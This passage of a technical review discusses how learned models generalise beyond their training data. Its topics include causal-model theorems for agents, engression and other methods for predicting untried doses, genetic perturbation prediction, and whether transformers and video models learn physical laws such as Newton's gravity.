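Under Theorem 1, if the agent has no regret under any of these shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the reward. The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose 20% of fields are diseased, and an adviser earns a point for correctly guessing whether a field is diseased without seeing it. An experimenter announces that a share q of the fields, chosen at random, will be deliberately infected. The probability of disease is now q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 0.375. If the adviser's guess changes at exactly that point, the experimenter can calculate that the original rate was 20%.

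The same method distinguishes causes from symptoms. If the adviser's switching point moves when the experimenter announces that every field has been irrigated, irrigation affects the disease. If the switching point stays the same when the experimenter dyes all the leaves yellow, yellow leaves are at most a symptom.

Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes, as long as their regret is at most δ. The reconstructed probabilities are then approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts (Theorem 3). Richens and Everitt also reconstructed causal models from the decisions of simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, and measured how the errors varied with regret.

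The theorems make two formal assumptions. The agent's decision must not change the variables that determine its reward, which is reasonable for a weather forecaster but not for a robot that moves objects. The best decision must also depend on the distribution, or the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The results hold for "almost all" environments, except finely balanced ones in which a variable has no influence on the expected reward. The most demanding requirement is that the shifts include interventions on every variable, even those the agent cannot observe.

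A predictor tested in a few new hospitals or regions is far from meeting that requirement, so good results there do not imply that it has learned a causal model. In the worked example, (X₁ + X₂)/2 predicts better than X₁ at every v below 3, and someone could find this rule by ordinary regression without knowing which variable causes which.

The theorem isn't a reason to prefer causal features either. An agent that knew the equations and was told v would predict (vX₁ + X₂)/(1 + v), with an error of v/(1 + v). At v = 3 its error is 0.75, while both fixed predictors have an error of 1. This agent uses X₂, an effect of the outcome, in every place, and its causal knowledge lets it give X₂ less weight where X₂ is noisier. Nastl and Hardt's results count against discarding non-causal features, which Richens and Everitt's theorem gives no reason to do.

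The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its decisions under all the shifts contain the same information as one. The theorem does not establish what form that information takes inside the agent or whether training will produce it. Richens and Everitt note that, without further assumptions, one generally cannot tell from data on two variables which causes the other. An agent trained only on such data could not adapt to every shift, however large its network.

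*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the argument from agents that face many shifts to agents that pursue many goals. An agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals over several steps must have learned how likely its actions are to lead to different states of its environment, and an outsider can recover those probabilities from its behaviour. This result covers agents whose actions affect their environment, which the 2024 theorem left out, but it doesn't apply to myopic agents, which optimise only the immediate result of each action. An optimal myopic agent doesn't need to learn how its environment responds, and much the same is true of an image classifier rewarded for one picture at a time.

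## Doses and interventions never tried

A farmer who has tried nitrogen doses between 1 and 2 units may want to know what a dose of 3 would do. With only one input, a dose of 3 is outside the support, the convex hull and the box around the data. Even if the mechanism is invariant, so that the same function g gives the yield at every dose, the farmer still doesn't know what g(3) is. Methods that search for invariant relations, such as IRM, do not determine g(3), because they compare settings where data exist.

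### What invariance leaves open

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that the gap remains if g could be any continuous function. For any predictor and any number c, some process produces the same training data but makes the predictor's worst-case error at new doses at least c higher than the best possible. This is true even if the training data determine g perfectly between 1 and 2.

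Researchers can make predictions again if they restrict which functions g could be. Suppose the data show that g(x) = x² between doses 1 and 2. The table gives the possible values of g(3) under different assumptions.

| Assumption about g | Possible values of g(3) |
|---|---|
| Continuous | any number |
| Continuous and increasing | any number above 4 |
| Slope never steeper than 6, up or down | −2 to 10 |
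| Smooth, and straight beyond dose 2 | 8 |
| Quadratic | 9 |

An exact prediction outside the support is possible only if any two allowed functions that agree on the support also agree everywhere else. The last two assumptions meet this condition. A limit on the slope gives only a range of predictions, which widens with distance from the training data, as the earlier bound on a network's error does.

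Outside a controlled trial, it can be hard to learn g even at familiar doses. If farmers give more nitrogen to poor soil, high doses will look less effective than they are. Economists deal with such hidden influences by using an instrument, a variable that affects the dose but has no other connection to the yield. The price of fertiliser might be one. NILE, a method by Christiansen and colleagues, combines an instrument with the assumption that g continues in a straight line beyond the training range. On simulated datasets of 200 points with a hidden influence, an existing instrument method did slightly better than NILE inside the training range but became unreliable outside it, where NILE did better. The simulated functions did continue in straight lines, so the test shows that NILE can use this assumption when it is true, but doesn't measure how often it is true.

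Neither an instrument nor a full set of measurements of the other influences is enough to determine the effects of new doses. *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) gives the example of estimating how many trial participants would have caught COVID-19 if everyone's antibody levels had been higher by the same factor. Participants who already had the highest levels would then have levels above any in the data, so the answer is undetermined without further assumptions, even if researchers have measured every factor that affects both antibodies and infection.

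### Noise before the function

Plots that receive the same dose usually have different yields. Most regression models treat this variation as noise added to the output:

Y = g(X) + η

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, instead consider noise added to the input:

Y = g(X + η)

For example, X could be the nitrogen that the farmer spreads, and η the amount by which the nitrogen already in the soil differs from the average. Suppose g(x) = x² and η lies between −1 and 1. At dose 2, the first model gives yields from 3 to 5, which contain no information about g(3). The second gives yields from 1 to 9. The highest yield is g(3), because a plot with a recorded dose of 2 and one extra unit in the soil has effectively received a dose of 3.

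The farmer doesn't know η for any plot, but can work out its range by comparing doses. At dose 1, the highest yield is (1 + 1)² = 4. At dose 2, the median yield is also 4, because the median of η is zero. If g is increasing, equal yields come from equal values of X + η, so the largest η equals one unit of dose. The highest yield at dose 2, which is 9, is therefore g(3).

This argument uses the spread of the yields as well as their average. A model that predicts only the average or median at each dose discards the information about g(3), even if the noise enters before the function. The argument also works only if g is monotone, meaning it always increases or always decreases. If yields rose and then fell, the highest yield would not necessarily come from the plot with the most nitrogen.

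### Learning the whole distribution

Engression is a neural network g(x, ε) that receives a random number ε as well as the dose x. Running it many times with different values of ε gives a distribution of yields for that dose. Training minimises the average of

|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ |g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|

where Y is a real yield and ε and ε′ are independent random numbers. This loss is the negative of the energy score, a standard measure of how well a predicted distribution fits. The first term is small when simulated yields are close to real ones. On its own, it would push the network to output the median every time. The second term rewards variation between simulated yields.

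Suppose real yields at some dose are 3 or 5 with equal probability. If the network always outputs 4, its loss is 1 − 0 = 1. If it outputs 3 or 5 with equal probability, the average difference is 1 both between a real and a simulated yield and between two simulated yields, so the loss is 1 − ½ = ½. If it outputs 2 or 6 with equal probability, its outputs vary too much, and the loss is 2 − 1 = 1. In general, only the true distribution gives the lowest possible loss.

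Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers g up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the highest training dose and η_max is the largest value of the noise. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the noise enters before the function and is symmetric, that g is smooth, curved and monotone, and that the training data cover every dose up to x_max. g only needs to be monotone within η_max of x_max. Another theorem covers a limited range of doses, provided the range is at least as wide as η_max and the slope of g has a limit. In the example, the range from 1 to 2 is just wide enough.

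Noisier data therefore allow predictions further out, and if the noise has no upper or lower limit, engression can in theory recover g everywhere. If the noise is instead added to the output of g, the same assumptions don't limit how wrong a prediction outside the support could be.

Knowing g up to 3 determines the median yield at dose 3, which is g(3) = 9, and the lower half of the yields, which depends on g between 2 and 3. The upper half depends on g between 3 and 4, which the data do not cover, so the average yield at dose 3 remains uncertain.

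### Simulations and real data

Shen and Meinshausen tested engression on four simulated functions, with training inputs up to 2 and noise that rarely exceeded about 2. They compared it with networks of the same design trained to predict only the mean or the median, and repeated each test 20 times. All the methods were accurate inside the training range. Outside it, the ordinary networks' predictions varied widely between runs. Engression's estimates of the median hardly varied between runs for inputs up to about 4, consistent with the theorem, and then began to drift from the true function. Increasing the noise extended the range over which the estimates were accurate.

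The main test on real data used 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science and public health. In each of 590 tests, a dataset was split at some value of the input, and the methods were trained on one side and tested on the other. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above the best method's in the same test. The networks' settings were chosen by cross-validation.

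| Method | Over 10% above the best | Over 30% above | Over 100% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Network predicting the median | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Network predicting the mean | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 62% | 28% |

Engression was clearly the most reliable, but the theorem cannot explain all of its success. The researchers predicted nearly every pair in both directions, for example one pollutant from another and the reverse. Unless the relation is a straight line, noise can enter before the function in at most one of the two directions, so the theorem's assumptions must have failed in many of the tests. Linear regression often came second, which suggests that many of the relations were close to straight outside the training range. Engression may have done better partly because it avoids wild predictions.

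### When the noise enters somewhere else

If the noise is actually added after the function is applied, engression can end up fitting a straight line. Under the model Y = g(X + η), a curved g makes yields more variable where g is steeper. If yields vary equally at every dose, the model can match that variation only with a straight g. Shen and Meinshausen prove that this happens for a quadratic function when the training data contain only two doses. For x² measured at doses 1 and 2, the line would be 3x − 2, which gives 7 at dose 3 instead of 9. That error is mild compared with what an unrestricted curve could produce.

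Noise that grows with the dose is a more serious problem, because it can imitate noise inside the function. Expanding the square gives

(x + η)² = x² + (2xη + η²)

The right-hand side describes the same yields as x² plus an error that grows with the dose. If that is right, a yield of 9 at dose 2 is a typical yield of 4 plus an error of 5, and we learn nothing from it about dose 3. The typical yield could follow x² up to dose 2 and then level off. Even unlimited data from doses 1 to 2 could not distinguish the two descriptions, because they imply the same distribution of yields there. The prediction of 9 at dose 3 depends on the assumption that the variation acts like extra dose.

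Engression also does not check that the dose causes the yield. If farmers give more nitrogen to poor soil, engression will learn the misleading pattern that results and extrapolate it. Later methods add causal assumptions. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) uses engression to model causal effects, including those of doses beyond the observed range, again by assuming that noise enters before the function. The *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) combines the energy score with instruments to handle hidden influences. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes that are categories or ranks, such as whether a plant survives.

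### Actions that work through hidden variables

An intervention often affects an outcome through something that nobody measures directly. Fertiliser raises the nitrogen level inside a plant's leaves, for example, and that level affects the yield. A camera can record the colour of the leaves, but not the nitrogen itself. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study this kind of problem with the equations

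Z = M₀A + V

X = g₀(Z)

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

A is the action (the fertiliser dose), Z is the hidden variable (leaf nitrogen), X is what the camera records, and Y is the yield. The training data contain A, X and Y. V and U are noise, and they may be related, for example because rain affects both leaf nitrogen and yield. A must be independent of both, as in a randomised trial. The aim is to predict the average yield for a new dose a*, which is the average of ℓ(M₀a* + V).

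The noise V acts inside ℓ, just as η acts inside g in engression. If V has no upper or lower limit, plots with doses between 1 and 2 can have any level of leaf nitrogen, so the data contain information about ℓ everywhere. Unlike in engression, the camera provides evidence about Z for each plot, so the method does not need ℓ to be monotone.

If researchers could measure Z, they would first fit a straight line to predict it from A and take the residuals as V. They would then model the yield as one function of Z plus another function of V. The second function accounts for hidden influences like rain, so the first is an estimate of ℓ. Finally, they would add each plot's V to the leaf nitrogen that the line predicts for dose a*, and average the estimated ℓ over these values.

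When Z is hidden, a network has to reconstruct it from the picture X, which is possible because A has a linear effect on Z. Suppose Z = A + V, where V is symmetric with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of Z at dose a is then a, which is a straight line when plotted against dose. If the network encoded each picture as Z³, the average at dose a would be a³ + 3a, which is curved. Penalising any curvature in the average during training can therefore rule out this encoding. The network must also be able to rebuild each picture from its code, so it cannot satisfy the penalty by giving every picture the same code.

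Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any representation that passes both tests equals Z up to a linear change of coordinates, such as a different unit or zero point. That is enough to predict the effect of a new dose, because a straight line in one set of units is still straight in another. The conditions include a smooth distribution for V, such as a bell curve, and pictures determined entirely by Z.

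The linear effect also lets researchers predict leaf nitrogen at doses they have not tried. Some restriction on the form of the effect is unavoidable. Christiansen and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee near-best predictions for new actions if an action's effect on the intermediate variable could be any continuous function and hidden factors influence both that variable and the outcome. This holds even if the outcome depends linearly on the intermediate variable.

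Finite data limit the range in practice. If Z = A + V and V follows a standard bell curve, half the plots at dose 3 have leaf nitrogen above 3, as do 16% of plots at dose 2. Half the plots at dose 6 have leaf nitrogen above 6, but only about 3 in 100,000 do at dose 2, so a trial would need an enormous number of plots to learn ℓ above 6.

In one simulated test, ℓ(z) was −2z + 10 sin z, which rises and falls repeatedly. The training data were 10,000 examples with actions in a limited range. A network that predicted Y from A alone failed outside that range, while the new method continued the curve almost perfectly when trained on the widest of the three ranges tested. In further tests with 2, 4 and 10 hidden variables, training actions lay between −1 and 1 and test actions between −3 and −1. The new method had much lower error than the ordinary network and similar error to a version that received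 the true Z.

The comparison favours the new method, because the ordinary network never received X. All the data also came from equations that matched the method's assumptions. The results confirm that the method can work when those assumptions are true, but not that real interventions satisfy them.

### Tests on genes and drugs

Biologists face this problem when they want to predict the effect of changing two genes at once from experiments that mostly change one. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025), von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues assume that each change shifts a cell's hidden state by a fixed amount, and that the shifts add up. They prove that the data then determine the effect of any new intervention that is a weighted sum of the training ones, with all interventions measured relative to a reference condition.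 The proof requires that the training experiments are varied enough and that the hidden state follows a bell curve.

The weights can be negative or larger than one, so this covers far more than the convex hull. Experiments that change gene 1 alone and gene 2 alone determine the effect of changing both, but not the effect of changing gene 3. When the intervention is a single dose, data from doses 1 and 2 determine the effect of dose 3, because the step from 1 to 3 is twice the step from 1 to 2. As the geometric account predicts, whether a new intervention's effect can be determined depends on its position relative to the tested ones, but an assumption about the mechanism sets the boundary.

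In a simulation, the trained network correctly predicted where a new intervention's hidden states would lie but still predicted the wrong measurements. Most of those states lay outside the region covered by the training data, so the part of the network that converts hidden states into measurements had to extrapolate. This problem doesn't arise in the theory because a bell curve extends over every possible value, whereas a finite sample covers only a limited range.

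The test on real data used about 88,600 leukaemia cells and 236 genetic interventions, 131 of which changed two genes. The network was trained on the single-gene changes and a quarter of the double-gene changes. It predicted the remaining double-gene changes better than earlier deep learning methods, but only about as well as linear regression on the raw gene measurements. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that these measurements are so noisy that a learned representation adds little.

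Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, apply the idea behind engression to combinations of treatments. In the earlier trial of nitrogen and phosphate, plots with one fertiliser gave no information about the interaction between the two. Their method, DExtrI, assumes that treatments interact through a curve applied to a weighted sum of the doses plus noise. Under this assumption, the noise in single-treatment data makes it possible to estimate the curve at higher totals, which helps to predict the effects of combinations.

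They trained it on experiments with single cancer drugs and tested it on combinations. The table gives the mean squared error divided by the variance of the training responses.

| Method | 38 drugs (O'Neil) | 101 drugs (ALMANAC) |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Additive network, no interactions | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary network | 2.52 | 0.81 |

DExtrI was clearly best on the first dataset, but on the second it did worse than a network that ignores interactions. Šola and colleagues also predicted how well small neural networks would perform when five of their training settings changed together, using 39 results per task in which only one setting changed at a time. All the test combinations were outside the convex hull of the training ones, and DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks. The proof behind DExtrI does not cover some simple curves,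 including polynomials such as x², and its networks do not enforce all the conditions the proof requires.

### Checking the assumption or avoiding it

The causal assumptions in these methods justify using the same function at old and new doses, and help separate a dose's effect from hidden influences. The value at an untried dose also depends on an assumption about the form of the function or the noise. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) combines several such guarantees in one framework. Models that agree on every training condition also agree on a new one only if the mathematical relations that connect the models extend to it.

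Assumptions about where noise enters are partly causal, so they can be easier to check than the shape of g at dose 3. The farmer could measure soil nitrogen on plots that all received a dose of 2. If soil nitrogen explains the differences in yield, that supports the model with noise inside the function. Plots with one extra unit in the soil would then provide direct evidence about yield at a total of 3 units, as long as soil and fertiliser nitrogen have the same effect.

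When researchers cannot make such a check, they can decline to extrapolate. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes replacing any dose that the data do not support with the nearest dose that they do, separately for each type of patient. The farmer, if asked about dose 3, would report the estimated yield at dose 2. That estimate needs no assumption about g outside the range of the data, but it is not an estimate of the yield at dose 3.

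## Planets and colliding balls: does the network learn the law?

Planetary orbits are a useful test of the causal account, because physicists know the mechanism that produces them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets follow ellipses with the sun at one focus. This describes a planet's path but doesn't explain it. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and a law for the force between two bodies:

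F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law covers falling stones and spacecraft. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law, or neither.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, each from a different solar system. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next item in a sequence, which here was a planet's next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training set had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet had stayed where it was.

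The new solar systems came from the same distribution as the training ones, so they were inside the support. For the real test, the researchers kept the orbits familiar but changed the task. They fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further, to output the force on a planet instead of the planet's next position. They began with the planets of our own solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network predicted the force poorly at the other points.

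In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, the network predicted only the strength of the force. The researchers then took five random samples of test points, which they called galaxies, and applied symbolic regression to the network's predictions for each sample. Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
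|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain r, so they give the same force at every distance. Under Newton's law, halving the distance quadruples the force. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of one law.

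The five formulas are weaker evidence than they appear that the network learned five different laws. All the samples came from one test set and one fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so if no short formula fits the predictions well, small differences between samples can change which one it returns.

For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, which shows that the search works when the predictions are good. But the oracle based each prediction on the forces in the two training examples with the most similar masses, positions and velocities, so it did not contain the law either. The researchers also chose the test points for their similarity to training examples. The oracle's success therefore supports the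 representational account, since nearby examples gave good predictions once the coordinates were right. It also means that recovering a law from a model's predictions does not prove that the model uses the law.

Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, probably gives the wrong year for this study. The article describes an experiment "this July" by Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, in which an orbital model produced a different incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. This description matches the study from July 2025.

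Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Language models have since become much better at physics. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Chang, 2026), a Russian translation of a *New York Times* article, reports that an OpenAI model scored 49 out of 50 on unpublished problems that take experts about a day each.

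Solving such problems is different from finding an unknown law in data. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) designed the DiscoverPhysics benchmark to test whether language models can find such laws. The models have to work out the laws of motion in 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours, so remembering Newton's law is not enough.

### What the probe measures and what it can miss

The force test is one use of what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, which is meant to reveal a network's assumptions from the way it generalises from a few examples. They also applied it to the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its answers for other sequences. They did this 100 times, with new random labels each time. A network that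 bases its answers on the board should always give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards.

For orbits, the labels were weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. On Othello, networks that almost always chose legal moves still had low scores. They tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves, which makes sense because the training task never required them to tell such boards apart.

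A network can learn something useful about the board that the probe does not detect. Before any training on Othello games, a transformer scored 0.71 for treating identical boards alike and 0.84 for distinguishing different ones, where 1 is perfect. After training, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. Yet the same training raised its accuracy on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces, from 75% to 96%.

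Another problem with the force test is that nobody could calculate the force on a planet in a new solar system from positions alone. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the planet's path around a much heavier star does not, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. The oracle, however, was given the masses.

Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this. In the larger test, they included two points with known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that only their relative sizes mattered. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be worked out from the bodies' movements around their common centre. Symbolic regression then gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r, which is still wrong. The hidden masses make the larger test harder to interpret,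 but they cannot explain all the failures.

### Balls that copy their neighbours

Networks that generate video face a similar test when they predict how objects will move. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of three simple situations: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in a curve. Each model saw the first three frames of a video, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then compared the balls' speeds in the generated frames with the correct speeds. In the tests outside the training data, a ball's speed or size was beyond its training range, so these tests were outside the box in those physical coordinates.

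For constant motion within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a larger one trained on 3 million. Measuring the speeds in perfect videos gave an error of 0.010, so the larger model had almost no room to improve. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 when trained on 30,000 videos, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million.

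The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers used a simulator with eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, and put four types in each video, which allows 70 combinations. They trained models on up to 60 of these and tested them on the other 10. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
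|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Kang, Yue and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than the number of videos. The table can't establish this on its own, because the number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, as the number of combinations increased. But the conclusion agrees with the earlier experiments on shapes and colours.

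The researchers then left gaps in the range of training speeds. When a model had trained only on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, balls that started at a speed in between tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the training ranges. With a smaller gap, the model kept most of the speeds correct. It also did better when the researchers filled part of the gap without increasing the number of videos.

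For collisions, the researchers removed square regions from the grid of starting speeds for the two balls. Errors were small in regions surrounded by training data and large outside the convex hull of that data. The hull separated easy cases from hard ones in these two physical variables, which it doesn't do in the pixels of a photograph. But the model also got the speeds in the wide gap wrong, although they were inside the hull, so distance from the training examples mattered too.

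The models also seemed to copy training examples. In one experiment, the training balls moved at speeds between 2.5 and 4, and the test balls moved more slowly. A model trained only on balls moving right showed the slow balls moving right, but too fast. When the training set also included mirror-image videos, the slow balls sometimes reversed direction. Kang, Yue and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating the most similar training video. If so, it must have compared something other than speed and direction, perhaps the ball's position in the first few frames. A ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so matching by velocity would not have reversed it.

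Other tests showed which features the models matched first. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a red square turned it into a ball as soon as it began generating frames. In all 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape. Tests of other pairs of features put colour first, then size, speed and shape. This supports the representational account, because a difference in colour counted for more than a difference in shape. A model that had learned the law of inertia would have kept a slow ball moving slowly, whatever the training examples looked like.

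### Newer video models

These were small models trained only on simulated videos, so the results do not show what later commercial models can do. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 produced a video of a basketball bouncing down stairs in a way consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) tested twelve leading models of the time and found that they still had trouble with realistic motion and physical plausibility. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities such as objects falling, but are not strictly constrained by physical laws.

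The newer tests usually measure something different. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical rules it obeys, such as that objects must not float or pass through each other. A ball that falls at twice the right speed could still get full marks. When a model has learned from a huge collection of videos, researchers also can't easily tell whether a scene is outside its training data. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model that shows an apple falling may be using what it has learned about motion or simply following a prompt that mentions a falling apple. More realistic videos therefore don't show that the newer models would pass the 2024 test. Showing that would require exact measurements at speeds known to be missing from training.

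### Across tipping points

Some systems change their behaviour abruptly when a condition passes a threshold, called a tipping point or bifurcation. For example, a chemical reaction may settle into a steady state at one inflow rate and oscillate forever at a slightly higher one. Predicting the behaviour beyond a tipping point is harder than continuing a curve, because the training data contain no example of it.

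Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied networks that learn from many recordings of one system under different conditions. In their experiments, "outside" means that a control parameter, such as the inflow rate, is outside its training range and the system behaves in a qualitatively different way. Each recording has its own number l, called a feature, which sets the network's weights:

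θ = θ_c + lθ_v

All the recordings share θ_c and θ_v. Earlier researchers had found that l often tracks the control parameter, even when the network isn't given that parameter. Extending l beyond its training values could in principle predict a new condition, but these predictions usually failed at tipping points. Trede and colleagues identified three causes.

In a real system, a control parameter usually affects only a few mechanisms. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of air circulation, has three variables and therefore nine local rates, which describe how each variable's rate of change responds to each variable. Its control parameter, ρ, directly affects only one of these rates. In the standard network, l can affect them all. If the network wrongly learns that a rate changes by 0.01 per unit of the parameter, the error in that rate is 0.1 when the parameter is 10 and 1 when it is 100.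 Such errors can create a false tipping point or hide a real one. Trede and colleagues therefore penalised the network for letting l affect many weights.

The feature l controls both where the system settles and how quickly it returns there after a disturbance. In the simple model dz/dt = h − wz, the resting point is z = h/w and the rate of return is w. Suppose w = l and h = 1 + 2l. As l goes from 1 to 10 to 100, the rate grows a hundredfold, but the resting point moves only from 3 to 2.1 to 2.01 and can never go below 2. If the real system's resting point keeps moving as l grows, the model cannot match it.

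The researchers addressed this with feature splitting, which uses one feature for the weights that affect the local rates and another for those that only shift the resting point. In the example, h would have its own feature and could grow as fast as necessary. In the Lorenz system, the rates change in proportion to ρ, while the resting points move roughly with the square root of ρ, so a single feature cannot track both.

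**Jumps in time.** Some networks predict a system's state at regular intervals instead of its rate of change at each moment. Suppose a quantity grows at rate p. Over a time step Δt, it is multiplied by

e^(pΔt) = 1 + pΔt + (pΔt)²/2 + …

A network whose weights change linearly with l can match the first two terms but not the squared one. If Δt is 0.1, the true factor at p = 1 is 1.105 and the linear approximation gives 1.1. At p = 10, the true factor is 2.718 and the approximation gives only 2.

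Neither remedy fixes this, but the researchers can estimate how far such a network can be trusted. They calculate the size of the missing squared term from the trained network's local rates and accept only the values of l that keep it below a chosen tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 0.02 requires (pΔt)²/2 ≤ 0.02, so p can be at most 2. This check needs no data from the new conditions, but it relies on the network having learned the simpler terms correctly. It also leaves out the higher terms, so it covers only one source of error and can't guarantee accurate predictions. Networks that directly learn the rates of change avoid the problem.

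In the tests, the researchers fitted a formula to the learned features and used it to extend them beyond the training range. They trained networks on the Lorenz system under conditions where it settles at one of two resting points. At ρ ≈ 24.74 the system becomes chaotic, meaning its motion never settles or repeats. Networks with and without the penalty fitted the training conditions about equally well, but the standard networks failed at the transition to chaos, while those with the penalty reproduced the chaotic behaviour well beyond the training range.

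The other main test used the Selkov system, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. Networks with split features were trained only on steady states, but they predicted both the start of the oscillations and the later return to a steady state. A standard network with two features that weren't assigned separate roles did not work as well.

These simulated systems fit the researchers' assumptions that the parameter enters the equations in a simple way and affects few mechanisms. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that other systems may not fit these assumptions. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling* (2026), a position paper from the same group, also suggests including simulated tipping points in the training data. The new behaviour would then be closer to that data, so predicting it would no longer require the same kind of extrapolation.

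### Kepler or Newton

The Lorenz and Selkov results are hard to explain by closeness to the training data, since the networks had never seen the kind of behaviour they predicted. The results support the causal account, because the remedies reflect how real mechanisms respond to a parameter. They also support the representational account, because the split features have to follow curves that a simple formula can continue. Linear regression succeeded on the distant exoplanets in the same way, once logarithms had turned Kepler's third law into a straight line.

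Building structure into a network can also change what it learns about orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, in which a graph neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) built in much weaker assumptions.

Liu and colleagues first looked for the cause of the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together in space. To test how well it had learned this, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal values fitted to match some known quantity. The best probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, so the network represented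 space poorly and would have had difficulty calculating the distance r in Newton's law.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions each network could see and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity inside it.

| Past positions available | Force (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
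|---|---|---|
| 100 | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |
| 2 | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it. With only two, it has much less of the curve to work with, but the laws of motion still determine the next position. If the time step is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration is proportional to the force. A network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to calculate something close to the force. The restriction supplied the structure of Newton's laws of motion without supplying the law of gravity.

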